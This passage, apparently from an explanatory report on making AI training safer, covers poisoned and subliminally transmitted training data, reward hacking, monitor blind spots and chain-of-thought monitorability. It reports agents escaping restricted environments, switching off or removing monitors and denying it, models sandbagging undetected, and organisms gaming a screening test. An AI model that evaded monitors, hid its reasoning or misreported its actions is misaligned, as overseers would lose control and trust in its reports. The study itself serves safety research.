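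Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to cause misconduct by mixing correct and incorrect examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Both figures are far above 1.2%, but Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as a lower bound, because earlier researchers had altered models' behaviour by planting much smaller shares of bad data.

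Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still showed no misconduct in tests.

Other experiments found harm at lower shares of bad data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that adding 1% of misaligned examples to ordinary fine-tuning data lowered the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 25%. The models' general abilities did not decline systematically, so a developer who tested only those could miss the change. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that accuracy and safety fell sharply when 10% of the data was incorrect. These thresholds are hard to compare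 because the experiments used different data and measured different kinds of harm.

The choice of test questions matters too. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data.

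| Insecure code in training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training data with only 5% insecure code still led to some misaligned answers to code-like prompts. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well on general questions but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Diluting bad data can therefore confine misaligned behaviour to situations that resemble the bad examples, which standard tests don't cover.

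The effect of bad data depends on which examples it contains, as well as on its share of the total. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples can lower the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed. A filter could therefore catch most of the bad data and still leave the most harmful examples.

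Some of the relevant material may come from much earlier in training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer could filter out such stories, but this would remove a lot of ordinary fiction, and the search does not show that models trained without them would behave better.

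Later training on good data can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues cut misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after 10,000 good examples, a GPT-4o model still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of code-like prompts, about ten times the rate without the code-like instruction. Training data that is 1.2% bad may therefore be unsafe, though it will probably not make a model openly malicious.

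### Correct answers, suspect reasoning

Even a perfect filter on the agent's answers can leave bad habits in the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer for one input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

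The experiment had four steps:

1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if it has to write special cases. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. Generate ten attempts at each problem and keep one that did not hack, if there was one.
3. Check the kept attempts with a language model and by hand, and remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
4. Fine-tune the model on those examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking.

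The model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind after training than before, although every answer in its training data was honest.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that came before the answers. In half of the kept attempts, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that finds the smallest of three numbers. It considered adding a condition to satisfy a faulty test, then wrote the function correctly. The filter kept the attempt because the function was correct, so training reinforced the thought about cheating along with the honest answer.

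Hacking fell when the researchers left the encouraging prompt in place during training. Without the prompt, training on GPT-4o-mini's honest attempts still reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but increased it in GPT-4o. Presumably GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had little to learn about considering a hack and more to learn from the honest endings. Every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

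One commenter on the post suggested that filtering had left mainly problems that were hard to hack, where the closest a model could come to hacking was talking about it. Azarbal and colleagues replied that drawing ten attempts per problem usually let them keep an honest one even where hacking was common. Another commenter objected to their comparison with a model trained only on hacks, which hacked just slightly more. That model had trained with the encouraging prompt, so it might have learned to hack only when asked. The objection weakens the comparison, but not the finding that hacking rose above its starting level.

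Several commenters proposed training on the answers alone, to separate the effect of the reasoning from any subtler influence in the code. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually uses the same prompt to generate attempts and to learn from them. The risk arises when a developer collects attempts under one prompt and trains on them under another, as often happens when one model produces data for the next.

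The developer could filter the reasoning as well as the answers. That would remove the most suspicious examples, but it could also favour models that consider cheating without writing it down (see the section on monitoring).

### Traits hidden in numbers

In the coding experiment, a careful reader could have noticed the suspicious reasoning. In the same year, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through data that never refers to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats one of their experiments.

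Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student trains on lists from a teacher without the instruction. When asked about their favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does, for several animals.

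The effect can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, the control student of one Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A filter would have little signal to detect. A simple classifier that tried to tell the panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

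Undesirable behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to hack a chess program it could not beat fairly. A student trained on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for the controls. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens (pieces of text), which carry more information than the numbers alone. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that an agent's preference for an unsafe action passed to a student through records of safe tasks, even after a keyword filter had cleaned them.

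#### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, while the student still has the original weights. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the model's outputs on the number lists. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with Δ is

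Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

Because the result is never negative, a small step cannot move the student's weights further from the teacher's, and it moves them closer whenever the teacher's training has changed its outputs on the lists. This is guaranteed whatever the lists are about, but only if the two models start from the same weights.

The calculation does not show how large the effect is, or whether the student moves far enough to acquire the trait. It also does not directly cover a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares such prompting with adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity. Traits that the researchers could not produce this way did not pass to students.

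#### When the effect disappears

Experiments suggest that a shared starting point matters. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. A Qwen student named cats in 2.0% of answers before training and 1.2% after learning from a cat-loving OLMo teacher.

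A teacher's preferences do not always pass to a student, even when the two share a starting point. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Preferences also passed more weakly through lists of chess moves than through numbers.

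*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of that addition. In the experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

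These results suggest that subliminal transfer is too fragile to occur in every training run. It may still occur in large commercial models, since Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI does not disclose. The students in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA, so their results do not show whether the effect persists under full training.

A developer can avoid the main known risk by choosing a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. Rewording the data is less reliable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits often still passed through paraphrased data, and that freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly and reduced task learning. A modified training method called liminal training reduced transfer while preserving much of the task learning. *Defence against the dark arts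 of distillation* (2026) reports another method that identified and prevented transfer without harming task performance.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Filtering has worked well on a large scale when the aim was to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To avoid working with dangerous material, they measured success on public questions about related but less harmful biology.

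The full filter has two stages. A program first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist. A small language model then classifies the rest as documents to keep or remove. About 91.6% of the documents passed the first stage, and filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the main training text. Many of these documents must have been harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues accepted the false alarms to reduce misses. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

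On tests that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the threat-related questions. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods that developers apply after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, but it quickly lost its effect when the model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

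The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous information well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage.

The result concerns knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it extends to dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and sometimes found that the resulting models were easier to manipulate into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so filtering out those documents removes the facts. Dispositions don't depend on such precise knowledge, and a model may need to understand bad behaviour in order to resist it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the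 experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand examples of bad code made a model behave maliciously even though it had never been trained on instructions to do so.

Filtering is therefore a good way to stop an agent from learning how to do something specific. It is much less reliable at preventing cheating, since an agent can discover how to cheat on its own during training.

### Confining what an example can change

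A developer who is unsure about some examples can still train on them, using the method described in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to limit which parts of the network they change. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask, usually made of ones, which let the adjustment through, and zeros, which block it.

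The designer can isolate bad behaviour by setting aside a region of the network and applying a mask so that flagged examples change only that region. Deleting the region after training then removes the bad behaviour, if the separation has worked.

If a good example is wrongly flagged as bad, only the removable region learns from it. Deleting that region then loses what it learned, much as if a filter had removed the example. An unflagged bad example can change the main network, though routing might reduce the damage, as a simple model shows.

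Suppose the log-odds of cheating are a + b, where a is stored in the main network and b in the removable region. If flagged examples have already raised b until the model usually cheats, an unflagged example of cheating barely changes a, for the same reason that an inoculation prompt weakens the effect of a bad example. Deleting the region then removes b, and the remaining log-odds, a, are close to their original value.

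This protection depends on the region responding to the missed example. If the flagged examples all alter test files and a missed one reads the answers from a log, b may have no effect on that example, in which case the main network learns the trick at full strength. The simple model also assumes that the two parameters add up. In a real network, the main part may come to rely on the removable region for useful work, and deleting the region would then damage good behaviour too.

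### Removing, relabelling or isolating

Once a filter has flagged an example, the developer can remove it, keep it with a corrected label, or isolate its effects. Removal is the simplest option and suits material that the agent does not need to learn. The developer loses some good data but can usually replace it.

Relabelling is useful when the agent has to recognise bad behaviour. A model that reviews code for security flaws needs to see insecure code, so a developer might keep such examples but state that the user requested them for teaching. Betley and colleagues found no broad misconduct in models trained this way. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested the approach, prompts that resembled the teaching requests triggered misaligned answers an average of 7.1% of the time in GPT-4.1, though only 0.3% of the time in GPT-4o.

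Rewriting the content can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false versions of the biology documents to the training data to make their models more resistant to relearning the facts. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

The harm from a false alarm also differs among the three options. In the original example, a third of the flagged examples, or 45 out of 1,000, were good. Removing them wastes good data, and relabelling them as bad teaches the agent that honest work was misconduct. Isolating them confines what the model learns from them to the removable region, so the developer can test the model with and without that region before deciding whether to delete it. Isolation therefore makes most sense when flags are unreliable and data is scarce, but it requires control over the training process,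 which a company using someone else's fine-tuning service may not have.

None of these choices helps if the filter examines only the content of data that another model wrote. The developer should also record the model and prompt that produced each example, and discard the whole batch if that model turns out to misbehave.

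## Monitoring agents while they evolve or train

A filter removes the kinds of bad behaviour its designer expects, but evolution or training can produce new kinds at any point in a run. The designer therefore also needs a monitor, a person or program that watches what agents do while they evolve or train. Acting on the monitor's findings is difficult because doing so can favour agents whose bad behaviour the monitor can't detect.

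### What to record

The score is the easiest thing to record, and a sudden rise in it is worth investigating. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by how high it raised the block that had started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top, and it kicked up its foot as it toppled over.

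Success that comes too early is also suspicious. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which made the simulator record hardly any stress on the plane or the pilot.

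The designer should record the best score as well as the average. If one agent in 1,000 finds a trick that raises its score by half, the best score may jump by 50% while the average rises by only 0.05%. A jump can also be a real discovery, so the program should save the agents from just before and after it for someone to compare.

Samples of behaviour can reveal tricks that don't show in the score. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to reverse its last result. A record of which inputs affected each network's choices would have exposed this, and presenting the items in random order fixed it.

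A record of each agent's ancestry takes little storage. Once someone finds a trick, the record shows where it began and which living agents may have inherited it. In reinforcement learning, saved copies of the network and full transcripts of its attempts serve the same purpose.

The last thing to record is a measure that the score doesn't use, such as hidden tests or an expert's opinion of a few samples. Marc Schoenauer evolved models of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions. The models scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert in seismic data dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock. A widening gap between the score and the separate measure during a run is a warning sign. If the score rises from 60 to 90 while the hidden tests only go from 55 to 57, most of the improvement is probably not real. The measure loses its value if the designer adds it to the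 score or keeps restarting the run until the measure looks good, which the section on screening covers.

### How often to look

If 5% of agents use a trick, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The faster the trick spreads, the more often the designer needs to take such a sample. With the earlier advantage of 1.5 offspring to 1, a designer who inspects 59 agents every five generations has at least a 95% chance of sampling one that uses the trick before it passes 29% of the population. If inspections are ten generations apart, the trick could reach 75% before the designer has that chance.

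This assumes that the inspector recognises the trick on seeing it and that the designer keeps looking. In the coding experiment by Lu and colleagues, the unprotected model's hacking did not rise sharply until update 72 of 160, so a designer who checked only the first 50 updates would have missed most of it.

### The organisms that stopped replicating under test

Lehman and colleagues describe a monitor that Charles Ofria of Michigan State University used to remove agents automatically. Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. The organisms could evolve to withstand harmful mutations, but they could also replicate faster by performing tasks that sped up their code. Ofria wanted to study only how they withstood mutations, so he tried to prevent any mutation from raising the replication rate.

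Whenever a mutation occurred, one researcher's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms appeared not to replicate during the test, so the system kept them, and in the main environment they replicated faster than their parents. Some mutations had happened to make replication depend on the inputs, and the test deleted the fast replicators without those mutations, so no organism had to understand the test.

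Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

A rough calculation shows why those odds were good enough. Suppose such an organism leaves 1.5 offspring per generation, against 1 for the others, and exact copies skip the test, so a lineage is tested only once while its advantage compounds. Each mutant that takes the test then has an expected 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 descendants after one generation and 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 after two.

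The repair that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. It probably worked because repeated measurements over time are harder to pass by luck than a single test. Comparing an organism with its distant ancestors also prevents small gains from adding up. If every generation replicated 1% faster than the last, a test against the parent might always miss the increase, but the rate would double in 70 generations.

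### How removal breeds unseen cheats

Ofria's test determined which organisms survived, so it was a selection pressure as well as a measurement. Any monitor that removes the agents it catches can also become a selection pressure. In the earlier population, 10% of agents cheat and leave 1.5 offspring for every 1 left by the rest. If a monitor detects and removes four fifths of the cheats, 2 undetected cheats remain for every 90 honest agents, and their offspring inherit both the trick and whatever hides it.

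| Generation | Share of cheats without a monitor | Share of cheats after removal | Share the monitor reports after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 14.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 56.2% | 0% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 90.7% | 0% |

Removing the visible cheats was not useless, since it delayed the takeover by about four generations. In general:

delay in generations = log(1 / share of cheats missed) / log(advantage)

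A monitor that detected 99% of the cheats would delay the takeover by about 11 generations. But in both cases the reports would stay at zero while cheating spread, so a designer who trusted them would think the problem was solved.

The result depends on offspring inheriting whatever made the monitor miss their parents. If the monitor missed each cheat at random, with a fresh one-in-five chance every generation, cheats would leave 0.3 offspring for every 1 left by honest agents. After ten generations, fewer than one agent in a million would be a cheat. In the Price equation, "cheats unseen" would no longer be the trait that spreads, because offspring wouldn't inherit being unseen. A monitor that uses several unrelated methods unpredictably comes closer to missing cheats at random than one with a fixed blind spot.

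How far unseen cheats spread also depends on how much hiding reduces the gain from cheating. If hiding removed most of that gain, so that an unseen cheat left only 1.1 offspring, unseen cheats would make up 5.4% of the population after ten generations instead of 56%.

The designer can discover a monitor's blind spot by closely inspecting a few agents that it has passed. This inspection has to use a different method, since the same monitor would pass them again. At generation ten, five random agents would include at least one cheat 98% of the time.

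### Informing people or changing the score

A designer can send the monitor's results only to people, or feed them back into the run by penalising, deleting or filtering out whatever the monitor flags. Feeding them back is faster and needs no staff, but it also favours behaviour that evades the monitor.

If the monitor only informs people, visible cheats have no disadvantage compared with unseen ones, so the monitor's reports still reflect how common cheating is. In the example, it would report that 8% of agents cheat, which is too low but enough to start an investigation. Suppose the designer takes two generations to find and close the loophole. By then 20% of the agents cheat, but if visible and unseen cheats used the same loophole, both lose their advantage. Even if nobody removes any cheats, their share then stays near 20%, or falls if trying the old trick wastes time, so at generation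 ten it is well below 56%.

If the monitor's verdict is kept out of selection, cheating continues while people investigate. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not if an agent is attacking somebody's servers. Stopping the run limits the harm without rewarding concealment, provided the designer then fixes the cause. If the designer instead keeps restarting until a run passes the monitor, the verdict becomes part of the selection.

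Feeding a monitor's verdict into the score can work. Lu and colleagues eliminated hacking on their new tasks with a penalty based on checks of how the code ran. It is hard to alter a test without leaving a trace in such checks. Penalties are riskier when the monitor relies on a sign that the agent can stop showing while it still cheats.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this reasoning, which robots and digital organisms never provided. A program that returns a hard-coded answer may look like a mistake unless the model has written that it will hard-code the answer to pass the test.

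In March 2025, Baker and co-workers at OpenAI reported that a language model monitoring an agent caught much more reward hacking when it had access to the agent's reasoning than when it had only the agent's actions. They also warned that penalising the visible signs of hacking can remove those signs without stopping the hacking.

The earlier group of 16 coding attempts, which included two honest solutions and six hacks, shows how this can happen. Suppose five of the six hacks mention the trick in their reasoning, and the grader gives those five a score of zero. Only three attempts still earn a point, so the reward for each rises from 1 to 2.1 standard deviations above average. One of the three is the hack whose reasoning doesn't mention the trick, so training now reinforces it about twice as strongly. The honest solutions get the same boost, so the penalty may still help if they are common.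 On a task that the model can hardly ever solve honestly, the penalty mostly teaches it to hack without mentioning the trick in its reasoning.

#### When graders see the reasoning by accident

Developers have accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that during Claude Mythos's training, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

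OpenAI found a similar fault when it built a program to detect such exposure and scanned its past training runs. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. A reviewer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused.

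Some doubt remains about whether training suppressed rare warning signs. If a model revealed a dangerous aim in one attempt out of 1,000, and training suppressed those remarks, average measures of how easy the model is to monitor would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%.

It is also hard to say how much pressure is safe. The reviewer guessed that the full training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, that graders saw the reasoning in up to 1.5% of it, and that seeing it changed their verdict 1% of the time. If the effect scales in proportion, the pressure was equivalent to

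10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

of training in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. That is a tiny share of the run, but still more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on this question has used.

In OpenAI's own experiments, such pressure left several properties of the reasoning unchanged. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. In its review, Redwood accepts this as good evidence for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but not for rare admissions of bad aims, which might disappear faster.

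Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it easy to monitor. Rewarding only the final output can also change how a model reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's output may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The reviewer thinks both effects could easily matter more than the accident did.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, the outlook for monitoring was good. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study in which reasoning models almost universally failed to steer their chains of thought. OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

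Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra could control its reasoning significantly better. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less of it, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the reasoning. Astra could also underperform on purpose without getting caught when researchers asked it to. The researchers found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

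Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly created no significant pressure. As this control increased, Astra also became better at solving tasks without writing any reasoning. This resembles a drop in how much hiding a plan harms performance. An agent that needs to write out a plan can conceal it only by doing worse at the task, and that protection weakens as the agent needs to write less.

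OpenAI also tested three kinds of monitor on Astra. One reads only the reasoning, one sees only the actions and their results, and one sees everything. The actions alone would be enough to detect many severe kinds of misconduct, such as highly destructive actions. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect from actions because it looks like a genuine lack of ability.

A monitor may raise fewer alarms because a model behaves better or because it reveals less, and the count alone can't show which. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned, and that is probably at least part of the explanation, since the serious category covers acts such as deleting data without permission, which are visible in a model's actions.

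Outside reactions were more pessimistic. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitoring will very likely be unable to do its current job within a year. Astra also uses an architecture called looped Transformers. Several safety experts fear that other companies will copy and extend it until models' reasoning is completely opaque, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control, so the experts' worry is mainly about later models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

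### Monitoring at OpenAI in 2026

Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in the evaluations that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. The company then tightened its rules, and by August it was monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

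*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) summarises guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in late September. The guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders and leaving it for the monitor, but developers should adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically when the monitor raises a high-priority alert.

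NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the four stages the system had by the end of October. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further check compares the transcript with network logs. The most advanced training runs skip the classifiers and start with the language model's review.

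Monitoring is done in stages because bad behaviour is rare. Suppose there are a million actions, 100 of them bad, and a classifier catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 20,000 actions, of which fewer than one in 200 would be bad. If a second check of the flagged actions caught 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would leave about 285 alerts, 30% of them real. People could read that many, but the two checks together would miss 14 or 15 bad actions, while the first alone would miss 5.

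OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers pass. If the reviewing model found three bad cases in that sample, the designer could estimate that the classifiers had missed about 60 in total. This sampling is the same remedy as inspecting agents that a monitor has passed, and it can find only misconduct that the second stage recognises.

The system has caught at least one real escape. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured address-lookup service. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. It also replayed the July attack with the new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after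 the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The replay is less convincing evidence than the September escape, because OpenAI ran it itself, already knew what the monitors had to find, and has published no independent validation.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine an earlier version of the monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

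Agents that write software can also interfere with their monitors. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a Russian report that relays the Financial Times, describes two incidents at OpenAI in October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to staff. A few days later, another removed a monitoring system and told employees that it had not. OpenAI reportedly said that both agents had treated ordinary coding instructions as permission. If the account is right, the agents needed only access to the monitor's code, not special training against it. A monitor should therefore run where the agents it watches can't edit it.

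OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from them, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

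## Screening finished agents before release

Monitoring shows how agents behave during a run, but the designer still has to decide whether a finished agent is safe enough to use. A screen is a pass-or-fail test for making that decision. If it includes enough trials and resembles the conditions of use, it also gives an upper bound on how often an agent that passes is likely to misbehave.

### An algorithm that can return nothing

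Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, describe learning algorithms with a screen built in. They call them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines undesirable behaviour with a function g, which is above zero for any agent that behaves unacceptably. If the user wants a robot to collide with something in at most 5% of episodes, for example, g is the robot's true collision rate minus 0.05. The algorithm a takes data D and returns an agent a(D), and it must satisfy

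Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the largest chance of returning an unacceptable agent that the user will tolerate.

The probability in this formula comes from the data. A particular robot either meets the 5% limit or doesn't, but the algorithm might receive misleading data. If the user collected new data many times and ran the algorithm each time, at most a fraction δ of the runs should return an unacceptable agent.

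The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the data into selection data and test data. One of the algorithms uses 20% for selection and 80% for the test.
2. Use the selection data to choose one candidate that seems likely to perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the test data to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour, with a chance of at most δ that the true value is higher.
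4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The test needs separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will usually look safer on that data than it really is. The algorithm can use the amount of test data to predict the margin of error and avoid candidates that would probably fail. One version doubles the predicted margin as a precaution.

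The algorithm must be able to return "No Solution Found" because the user may supply too little data or ask for something impossible. This output is most useful when the user already has an acceptable policy and can keep using it. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the formula, so the designer has to check how often the algorithm returns a usable solution.

Thomas and colleagues argue that a limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight. A user can decide what collision rate is acceptable without knowing anything about the candidates, whereas the right weight depends on how performance and collisions trade off. A penalty also relies on the available data, and a harmful agent can look harmless by luck when the sample is small.

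### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

Thomas and colleagues first tested the approach by using nine entrance exam scores to predict the average grades of 43,303 Brazilian students in their first three semesters at university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, the University of Massachusetts team's own summary, gives the difference in average error as about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The researchers required this difference to be within 0.05 points, with roughly 95% confidence. Two versions of their algorithm met this requirement, and neither ever returned "No Solution Found".

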